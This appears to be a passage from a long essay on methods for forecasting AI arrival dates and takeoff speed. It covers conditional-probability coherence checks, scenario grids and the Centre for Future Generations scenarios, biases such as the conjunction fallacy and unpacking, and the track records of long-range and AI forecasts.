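In a real study, experts first give each event a probability. Then, for every ordered pair of events, they estimate the new probability of the second if the first occurs. Ten events require 90 of these estimates, and forty require 1,560. Gordon thinks experts are likely to fall asleep before they finish.

The experts can't answer however they like, because the rules of probability connect their answers. For any two events A and B,

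P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

The last probability in this equation has to lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the limits for P(A given B):

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

A lower limit below 0 becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. In Gordon's example, A has a probability of 0.50 and B has a probability of 0.60, so P(A given B) must be between 0.17 and 0.83.

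Suppose a forecaster gives late AI a probability of 0.60 and a fast takeoff 0.50, but gives a fast takeoff 0.90 if AI is late. Out of 100 equally likely worlds, AI is late in 60, and takeoff is fast in 54 of those. But the forecaster also said that takeoff is fast in only 50 of all 100 worlds, so at least one of the three probabilities has to change.

This is a coherence check, which tests whether someone's probabilities obey the rules of probability. People can run it before AI arrives.

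Answers can stay within the limits and still contradict each other. In one of Gordon's sample matrices, event 1 has a probability of 0.25 and event 2 has a probability of 0.40. The probability of event 2 rises to 0.50 if event 1 occurs, and that of event 1 rises to 0.60 if event 2 occurs. Both conditional probabilities are within their limits, but the first implies a 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 probability that both events occur, while the second implies 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24.

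In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo (2023) measure how many times more likely one event becomes when another occurs, which makes this kind of mistake easy to see. The ratio equals P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)), so it must be the same in both directions. In Gordon's matrix it is 1.25 in one direction and 2.4 in the other.

One could reasonably defend the matrix by reading it causally, since one event may strongly affect another and hardly be affected in return. But then the numbers aren't conditional probabilities, and Gordon's limits don't apply to them. The question's wording allows both readings. A survey that asks "If AI arrives after 2040, what is the chance of a fast takeoff?" has the same problem, because some experts will answer about worlds where AI happens to be late and others about the effect of delaying it.

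Gordon admits that nobody has shown that people judge conditional probabilities better than ordinary ones. Roponen and Salo add that experts find it hard to give fully consistent numbers, and that most cross-impact methods don't produce probabilities for whole scenarios. Their method accepts inconsistent statements and uses optimization to derive a probability for every combination of outcomes. Eleven factors with three outcomes each make 177,147 combinations. The result is a joint forecast, a single distribution over several quantities. A factor can be the date of an event, so in principle the method could cover AI's arrival date and the length of takeoff.

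### A grid for AI timelines and takeoff

Few discussions of AI go that far, and the two-by-two grid is much more familiar. OpenAI's 2023 statement of its plans, Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, describes one with short or long timelines on one axis and slow or fast takeoff on the other. Filled in with some of the arguments about overhangs and difficulty, it could look like this:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
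|---|---|---|
| **Early AI** | AI soon takes over AI research, better software leads quickly to still better software, and superintelligence follows within months. | AI soon takes over AI research, but slow experiments and a shortage of chips stretch takeoff over many years. |
| **Late AI** | Researchers search for decades for a missing idea. Once they find it, they can run it on a huge stock of existing hardware. | Every stage of the work is hard, including the stages after human level, so AI arrives late and then improves slowly. |

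All four stories can be believable whether or not later AI implies faster takeoff, because drawing the grid only requires thinking that each cell is possible. Read as an association, the claim is that fast takeoffs make up a larger share of the bottom row, where AI arrives later, than of the top row, where it arrives earlier.

Drawing the axes at right angles also suggests that they vary independently, but Altman argues that short timelines are "more likely" to lead to a slow takeoff. A grid of stories can't represent that claim, because it doesn't show how likely each story is.

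Three invented forecasters show how much the grid leaves out. The numbers are percentages.

| Forecaster | Early, fast | Early, slow | Late, fast | Late, slow | Fast given early | Fast given late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 67 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 75 | 33 |

Forecaster A accepts the claim, B thinks timelines and takeoff are unrelated, and C believes the opposite of A. All three could agree on the same four scenarios. They would also agree on each axis separately, since each gives a 60% chance of late AI and a 50% chance of a fast takeoff. Their disagreement appears only when they give a probability for each scenario, or for a fast takeoff given early AI and given late AI.

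### Nine yes-or-no questions about AI

A more elaborate exercise can avoid some of the grid's limits. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on a set of AI scenarios for policymakers from August 2024 to April 2025. Its team began with 25 parameters that could affect big decisions about AI, then narrowed them to nine by leaving out those that mostly acted through others ("upstream") or mostly followed from others ("downstream").

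Each of the nine parameters became a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, "automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold. Others cover whether developers have a reliable way to align very capable AI, whether one developer is at least a year ahead, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have agreed to binding limits on AI development.

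Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team went through pairs and triplets of answers and threw out those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they ruled out an escalating race between the US and China without automated AI R&D, which removes 128 combinations. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and wrote these up year by year. Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government commented on the drafts, and some comments changed the outcomes. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after the feedback they added an ending with a long standoff.

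This method is far more careful than picking two axes, but it is no better suited to the claim about later AI. The arrival date isn't among the nine parameters. The original 25 included "discontinuous take-off", which the team defined as going from 50% automated AI R&D to superintelligence in under a month. They left it out of the final nine because they thought it mostly raised the chance of misalignment.

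The team linked the pace of progress to takeoff by hand in its scenarios. In the Takeoff scenarios, the computing power used in the largest training run initially grows 3.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the scenarios where progress stalls. These growth rates don't show how often the team thinks fast early progress would end in a fast takeoff.

Some of the omissions could mislead readers who treat the scenarios as a sample of likely futures. The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) don't lead to large-scale misuse. They say they omitted this outcome because misuse matters more for policy, "not because it is unlikely". But such models lead to large-scale misuse in every scenario that includes them, so a reader who counted scenarios could conclude that this outcome is certain.

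### The dispute over probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and think about the decisions leading to it. Many planners would agree. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, he argued, so they fail when a major change comes. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes the traditional view that managers should treat all the scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each.

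Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, makes a more theoretical case. One of his objections, as Roponen and Salo summarize them, is that people must list every possible outcome before they can divide probability among them, which nobody can do. He also objects that the processes behind events change over time and that the probabilities are subjective. Roponen and Salo think their method partly answers the first objection, because planners can add outcomes or split existing ones later. They concede that computation can't easily solve the other two, although questioning experts carefully might help.

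The problem of unlisted outcomes is less serious for a narrow question. "Takeoff lasts less than a year" and "it doesn't" cover every case, as long as the rules specify how to treat a takeoff that never starts. Subjectivity is harder to avoid, but leaving out the numbers doesn't remove it, because choosing which scenarios to write is also subjective.

Treating all scenarios as equally likely doesn't avoid probabilities either. If each cell of the AI grid gets 25%, a fast takeoff has a 50% chance whether AI is early or late, so the planner has rejected the claim that a fast takeoff is more likely if AI is late, without giving a reason. Suppose the planner then splits the late, fast cell into two stories, one about a missing idea and one about a sudden end to a pause. With five stories at 20% each, the chance of a fast takeoff is 67% if AI is late and still 50% if it is early, so the planner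 now accepts the claim only because one scenario was split in two.

A planner could defend "prepare for each" as advice about what to do rather than what to believe. That defense works for plans that are useful in every cell, such as writing emergency rules in advance. But the advice doesn't help much with a pause, which might prevent a disaster in one cell and cause one in another, so anyone deciding on a pause has to weigh the cells against each other.

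Readers will probably supply their own probabilities if planners don't. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), by Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants understood "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way. The experiment wasn't about AI, but it gives reason to doubt that calling a story plausible stops people from taking it as likely. Derbyshire, who has argued against using probabilities, prefers to adapt scenario planning so that people consider surprising extremes. A later note about the dates in *AI 2027* suggests that its writers ran into a similar problem.

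Planners who avoid likelihoods may also use forecasts without drawing attention to them. To make their scenarios easier to compare, the team at the Centre for Future Generations estimated how AI would score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. Their estimate for the end of 2025 in the Takeoff scenario was the same as the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus. A policymaker would surely want to know that the team's most dramatic scenario started from a middle-of-the-range forecast for 2025.

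Wack's three miracles show that numbers and stories can work together. The story made managers see what their plans depended on, and the 30% estimates showed how unlikely it was that everything would go right. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a more systematic way to combine the two. It follows a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write groups of forecast questions that give early signs of which scenario is coming.

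## How scenarios distort judgments of probability

Probabilities for scenarios usually have to come from people's judgment, and a story can change that judgment. Mostly it makes a detailed future seem too likely. But forecasters who break a future into many necessary steps and multiply the probabilities can get a number that is far too low.

### More detail can make a future seem likelier

Two things can't both happen more often than one of them does:

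P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

AI can't be more likely to arrive late and take off fast than to take off fast, because every world in which it does both is also a world in which it takes off fast. Psychologists call judging otherwise the conjunction fallacy.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who was outspoken and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. The great majority of their participants thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

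They also tested 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. In a similar test, Canadian students put the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned over 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the probability of a California earthquake that caused such a flood at 3.1%.

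*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, rules out the objection that forecasters who saw only the suspension took it to mean a suspension without an invasion, because each group saw only one version. A better objection is that the mention of Poland was useful. Some forecasters may not have thought of an invasion, and may have had good reason to raise their estimates once reminded of it. In that case, the answers to the shorter question were too low. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which was further off.

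Confusion about the word "probable" doesn't explain the results either. In another test, 59 students imagined betting on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could bet on red-green-red-red-red, or on the same sequence with a green added at the end. The shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, yet 63% preferred to bet on the longer one.

People are especially prone to this error when they judge scenarios, because the events in a scenario tend to cause one another. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was changed so that the man over 55 was a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake.

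A story about late AI has the same form. Researchers search for decades for a missing idea while hardware accumulates, so the delay gives a reason for the fast takeoff. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people estimate the probability of a cause and its effect together, they start from the probability of the effect given the cause and don't lower it enough to account for the chance that the cause doesn't happen. Suppose a forecaster gives late AI a probability of 0.60, and a fast takeoff 0.60 if AI is late. The probability of both should be 0.36. If the forecaster says 0.45 instead, anyone who works backward will get 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 for a fast takeoff given late AI. The forecaster will seem much more confident than they are that takeoff will be fast if AI is late.

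### Describing one outcome and leaving the rest vague

Describing an event in more detail can make people judge it more probable, even when the longer description covers exactly the same cases. For example, people tend to judge "a death from a car crash, drowning, electrocution or some other accident" more probable than "an accidental death". In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Listing the specific ways an outcome could happen, which they call unpacking, raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternatives lowers it.

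Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the same description of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack and asked each to judge the probability of one of four possible outcomes. The average probabilities were 14% for dying in the hospital, 26% for leaving but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes must occur, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

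The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Among 149 medical students, one group put the same man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78% on average, and another put his chance of dying during it at 21%, for a total of 99%.

A survey on takeoff could easily repeat the Tel Aviv result by asking one panel about takeoffs shorter than a year, another about takeoffs of one to three years, and so on. A single question about whether takeoff will last less than a year avoids this, but its wording can still distort the answer. If the question describes three routes to a fast takeoff and none to a slow one, a fast takeoff will probably seem more likely and a slow one less likely. The two probabilities will still add up to 100%, so a coherence check won't reveal the distortion.

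Unpacking can also affect decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and told all of them that many diagnoses were possible. 20% recommended a brain scan when the description named only sinusitis as an example, and 32% did when it added four more serious possibilities. A minister may react similarly to a briefing that details five disasters on one side of a decision and lists only "other outcomes" on the other.

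### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Examples of a specific category can be easier to think of than examples of a broader category that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list seven-letter words of one kind. Those asked for words ending in "ing" averaged 6.4, while those asked for words with "n" in the sixth place averaged 2.9, even though the second category includes every word in the first. Other students estimated how many of each would appear in four pages of a novel, and their median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" in the sixth place. If words seem more common when examples come to mind easily, futures that are easy to imagine may also seem more probable.

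In *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports testing whether scenarios distort political experts' probability judgments. According to Econlib (2006), the experts worked through many possible futures for Canada, including its breakup, and for Japan's economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and in the Canadian case the average expert's probabilities added up to 158%. The experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened, so their forecasts became less accurate.

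The scenario exercise did the most harm to experts who were normally better at forecasting. Tetlock divided experts into foxes, who think flexibly and tentatively, and hedgehogs, who fit everything into one big theory. On a scale where the average expert scores 0 and random guessing scores −0.01, Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives foxes a score of 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025. Foxes took the scenarios seriously and their scores fell, most of all when they were judging their own specialty. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their scores stayed the same.

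Foxes may be vulnerable to scenarios because they change their beliefs readily, which usually helps them forecast well. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes who were surprised by events changed their beliefs by about 59% as much as they should have, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Someone who responds more to evidence may also respond more to a good story, even though a story isn't evidence. Specialists probably find it easier to fill in such a story with convincing detail.

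The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence against scenarios than the probabilities that added up to 158%, which are wrong whatever happens. The loss of accuracy comes from only two topics, and Canada stayed together. If it had broken up, experts who had raised their probabilities of a breakup would have looked more accurate.

Dividing every answer by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but that corrects the forecast only if the exercise inflated every outcome by the same proportion. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff 40% and a slow one 60%, then reads a gripping story about a fast takeoff and raises it to 60% without lowering the slow one. Scaling both back to a total of 100% gives 50% each, so the fast takeoff is still ten points higher than before the story.

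### When multiplying steps gives too low a number

Anyone who distrusts stories may prefer to break a forecast into parts. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used ten steps and reached a probability of 0.4%. Their standard was high, since by 2043 AI would have to be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and already be in use on a large scale. They then applied the same method to 2100, by which time they thought the speed of learning would no longer matter.

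| Step, given that the earlier ones succeed | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running AI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Good robots become cheap and common | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
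| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All steps | 0.4% | 41% |

Multiplying is correct as long as each number takes the earlier steps into account:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that forecasters who break an outcome into steps may overlook other routes to it, or may judge each step as if they knew nothing about the others. They cite Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump, the eventual nominee, had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver treated the race as six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than forecasters first thought, so his chance of surviving the sixth is probably higher than 50%.

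Suppose a fast takeoff requires AI to be able to write all the code, choose good experiments and design better chips, and each of these has a probability of 0.5. If the three are independent, the probability of all of them is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

But they may share a cause. Perhaps current training methods are either good enough for all this or not, with even odds. If they are, each ability has a probability of 0.9. If they aren't, each has a probability of 0.1. Each ability still has a probability of 0.5 overall, but the probability of getting all three is now

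0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

Suppose a scenario requires AI to gain three abilities, each with a probability of 0.5. If the abilities were independent, the probability of getting all three would be 0.125. But once AI has the first, current methods are probably good enough, so the probability of the second rises to 0.82, and that of the third, given the first two, to 0.89. Multiplying 0.5 by these conditional probabilities gives about 0.36, almost three times as high. If the three abilities always came together, the probability would be 0.5.

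Forecasters can also set the probability of each step slightly too low because nothing feels certain. Suppose a stage of development has an 80% chance of success and someone splits it into four smaller steps. Each step needs a probability of about 95% to keep the total at 80%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 85% will get a total of 52%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided these mistakes. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover almost any route to transformative AI, which is fairly convincing for chips and power, since any such AI would need them. But half of the list is things that could slow AI down, and it has no separate entries for things that could speed it up. For instance, a war could interrupt chip production, but it could also make governments spend far more on AI.

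They also say their numbers are properly conditional. They assumed that a world on its way to transformative AI would build chip factories much faster than today's and face more regulation and a higher risk of war. But their 70% for wars rests partly on the danger that China invades Taiwan and cuts off most of the world's AI chips. By that point in the list, chip production has already grown massively, and some of the new factories would probably be outside Taiwan, so an invasion should do less damage to the supply.

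Their final defense is that the same method gives 41% for 2100. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps therefore doesn't have to produce a tiny number, but the 41% comes from treating most of the steps as nearly certain, so it doesn't show that the 2043 numbers are right.

Small errors in ten steps compound quickly. If every true probability were 1.2 times its estimate, capped at 100%, the final probability would be 1.9%, nearly five times the original result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that it is hard to get much above 10% within their framework, even with very generous numbers. That is true if one adjusts the steps one by one, but a shared cause could raise many of them together.

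The obvious shared cause is AI that speeds up research, which would make better algorithms, cheaper computing, good robots and new chip factories all more likely by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this and thought it unlikely to matter much in time. They argue that steam engines, electricity and computer chips each helped people make more and better versions of the same technology, yet still took decades to have their full effect. They also think that research is limited by how much people will spend on it, not by a shortage of intelligence. So the 0.4% looks like a forecast about timelines but depends heavily on assuming a slow takeoff. The November 2026 estimate by Lifland and colleagues, that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast, counts against that assumption. This is a better reason to distrust the 0.4% than the fact that it comes from multiplying ten numbers.

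An appendix to their paper illustrates support theory well. They list 20 ways in which the world might not get transformative AI by 2043 and two in which it might, which would suggest a neutral starting point of 2/22, or 9%. They concede that someone could just as well list two failures and 20 successes, and start from 91%.

### The most likely path and the median

A scenario can give the wrong impression of when AI will arrive even if every step in it is the most likely one. Suppose AI has to go through three stages, and each independently takes one year with probability 0.6 or three years with probability 0.4. A writer who picks the most likely length for every stage will describe a three-year path. That path is the most likely sequence, but its probability is only 0.6³ = 0.216, and the median total time is five years.

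Everything in the story is plausible, so readers may not notice that it leaves out delays. Each delay is unlikely, but it is normal for some to occur. In this example, about 78% of futures are slower than the story. *AI 2027* was also faster than its writers' median forecasts, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests thinking of it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario".

If a single unknown made all three stages fast or all three slow, the three-year path would have a probability of 0.6, and the median would also be three years. So a writer can't tell how typical the most likely path is without knowing how closely the stages are linked.

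### When scenarios help, and which remedies work

Scenario consultants often present their method as a cure for overconfidence, and there is some evidence for this. Redelmeier and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Some doctors divided 100% among two diagnoses and "none of the above", while others were given three more diagnoses as well. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, but it and the three added diagnoses together got 69% on the long list. The probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31% to 16%. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that doctors reduce overconfidence by spelling out the alternatives to a favored diagnosis. Their experiment shows that this lowers confidence, but it can't show that 16% was more accurate than 31%, because the patient was fictional.

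Someone who is sure that takeoff will last one to two years could work out how it might last three months or fifteen years. This would probably widen their range. Whether it would improve the forecast depends on how overconfident they were to start with.

Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, and a scenario exercise raises everyone's probability by 25 points. A forecaster who started at 5% ends up at 30%, and their expected Brier score improves from 0.27 to 0.21. A forecaster who started at 30% ends up at 55%, and their expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.27. The second case may be roughly what happened to Tetlock's foxes. The hedgehogs were more overconfident and so could have benefited more from the scenarios, but they ignored them.

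The best-tested remedies are for the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. They then changed the questions in small ways.

| Version of the questions | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
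| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Training also helped. Only 28% of a group of advanced students who had taken statistics made the error in the original version. But the remedies are less reliable for vivid descriptions. Explaining the rule helped much less with the Linda problem than with the colored die. The remedies also work by getting people to compare two numbers, and a reader of a single scenario may never think about the simpler event. When people couldn't compare the two statements directly, those trained in statistics did no better on the Linda problem than those without training.

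A survey about later AI could use the same remedies by asking each forecaster to imagine 100 possible worlds and estimate how many have late AI, how many have a fast takeoff, and how many have both. The questions should describe fast and slow takeoffs in equal detail. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research team, later combined scenario exercises with a warning not to let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 1.

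For long chains of steps, forecasters could estimate the probability of the whole outcome before they see the steps, then compare it with the product of their probabilities for the steps. Earlier studies cited by Tversky and Kahneman found that people generally give the whole a higher probability than their estimates for the parts imply. A large difference is a reason to look for inflated detail in the story and missing links between the steps, though it doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

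## How accurate scenarios and long-range AI forecasts have been

Laboratory experiments show how scenarios can distort judgment, but they don't show whether learning to use scenarios makes people worse at forecasting real events. The Good Judgment Project tested this with a randomized experiment. The project was one of five university teams in a 2011–2015 forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

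### A randomized test of scenario training

The first year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament started with 2,246 people, 653 of whom traded in prediction markets. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports how training affected the other 1,593. The researchers randomly assigned these people to no training, scenario training or probability training. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to work in teams.

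Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch out for overconfidence.

Most of the questions were about world politics, and they stayed open for about three months on average. The project used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The table gives first-year scores for questions that stayed open at least a month, averaged over the three ways of working.

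| Time of the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Over the whole year, scenario training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more. Scenario training helped mostly in the first week, perhaps because imagining several outcomes is most useful before much news has come in. Probability training's advantage may not be robust, though. The project's researchers later found that among people who had attempted more than 30 questions, scenario training reduced Brier scores by 11% and probability training by 10%.

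For the second year, the team kept only the approaches that had seemed most effective. It dropped scenario training as a separate course and randomly reassigned its participants to probability training or no training. In the middle weeks of a question, trained people who worked alone scored 0.36 and untrained ones 0.39, while trained teams scored 0.28 and untrained teams 0.32. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that training improved accuracy in all four years, but also that the team merged the two courses into one, so we can't tell from the later results how much the scenario part contributed.

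Choosing good forecasters made a bigger difference than training them. The team put the best 2% of first-year forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite groups, which scored 0.19 in the same middle weeks.

The experiment is compatible with Tetlock's Canadian exercise, in which scenarios inflated the probabilities of every outcome, because the project's course taught people to consider many futures briefly and nobody had to work through a long, detailed story. The experiment's questions resolved within months, so its results are weak evidence about forecasts for 2040. According to Kokotajlo, comparing an event with similar past events was the only technique in the course clearly linked to better scores. That is discouraging for anyone forecasting takeoff, which has no close precedents.

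### Forecasts made decades ahead

Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Brazil were to openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He also asked the 1997 group how likely particular borders were to change over the same periods. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them.

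On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 (on the usual scale from 0 to 1), and everyone else averaged 0.057. Someone who knew in advance how often such changes would occur overall, and gave every question that probability, would have scored about 0.08. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, while using the overall frequency for every question would have scored about 0.13. Forecasts got worse as the forecast period got longer, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

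Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they describe their test as "easy questions in a placid period of history". AI capabilities change fast, and a takeoff would be turbulent.

Tetlock and colleagues also show how a single rare event could reverse forecasters' rankings. In 1997, the proliferation specialists thought a nuclear war within 10 or 25 years was less likely than the other forecasters did. No war came, so the specialists scored 0.01 and the others 0.06 (lower is better). If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. A fast takeoff could reverse the rankings of AI forecasters in the same way. If they estimate every year how likely one is to start in the next twelve months, those who consider it nearly impossible will have the best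 scores until the year it happens.

Another finding is that people often raise their estimates too little as the period gets longer. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens within T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 20% chance over five years therefore becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or higher ended up below what this formula implies. AI timelines can contain the same mistake. Someone who gives advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and 25% by 2050 is giving it only about a 6% chance of arriving in the twenty years after 2030 if it hasn't arrived by then. They could believe that, but they would need a reason to think its arrival becomes so much less likely after 2030.

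Most old long-range forecasts are hard to score. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a review from Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and that most of their forecasts can't be compared with any simple baseline. Even a forecast with an exact number can be hard to grade. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so whether the forecast counts as correct depends on how large an error the grader allows.

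Short-range predictions can have the same problem. The annual State of AI Report makes predictions for the following year and grades them publicly. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. But the predictions don't come with probabilities, so readers can't tell whether getting 48% fully right is good. Predicting only what everyone already expects would easily raise the hit rate.

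### What forecasters expected of AI

Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Most of its 172 questions are still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 that had answers by mid-2025. Several of these were about AI progress, and the table shows the probability each group gave the actual outcome on four AI benchmarks.

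| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. They expected climate technology to progress faster than it did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

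Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did worse than both a rule that assumes no change and one that continues the current trend. The crowd's median forecast was much better than a typical individual's but didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, on which such rules do well. But assuming no change would have failed badly on the four AI benchmarks.

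The tournament also asked when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, solve interview-level programming problems and meet two other conditions. Hadshar reports a median of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but 2060 looks much too late after the progress of 2025 and 2026.

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Around the start of 2025, they forecast where AI would be by the end of the year. Their median forecast for the top AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. They also came very close on METR's machine-learning tasks, but underestimated AI's score in cybersecurity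 competitions by 20 points. Their biggest mistake was predicting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, when it reached $30.4 billion.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, made new forecasts in mid-January 2026. By early March, her forecast of how long a coding task AI could complete already seemed clearly too conservative (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). If a leading forecaster's prediction for a single year can seem too conservative after about seven weeks, forecasts of AI capabilities for the 2040s need very wide ranges.

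### The 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story with a chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026. He made it as realistic as he could but didn't expect every detail to come true.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) is an outsider's assessment of the scenario's chapters up to 2024. The grader found 35 predictions and judged them in about an hour, mostly by intuition. Nineteen were right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. The share that was fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. Technical predictions seemed to be more accurate than predictions about society.

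The average score is 1.3 points, counting two points for each right prediction and one for each partly right one. Isaac Asimov's predictions averaged 0.8 on the same scale, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

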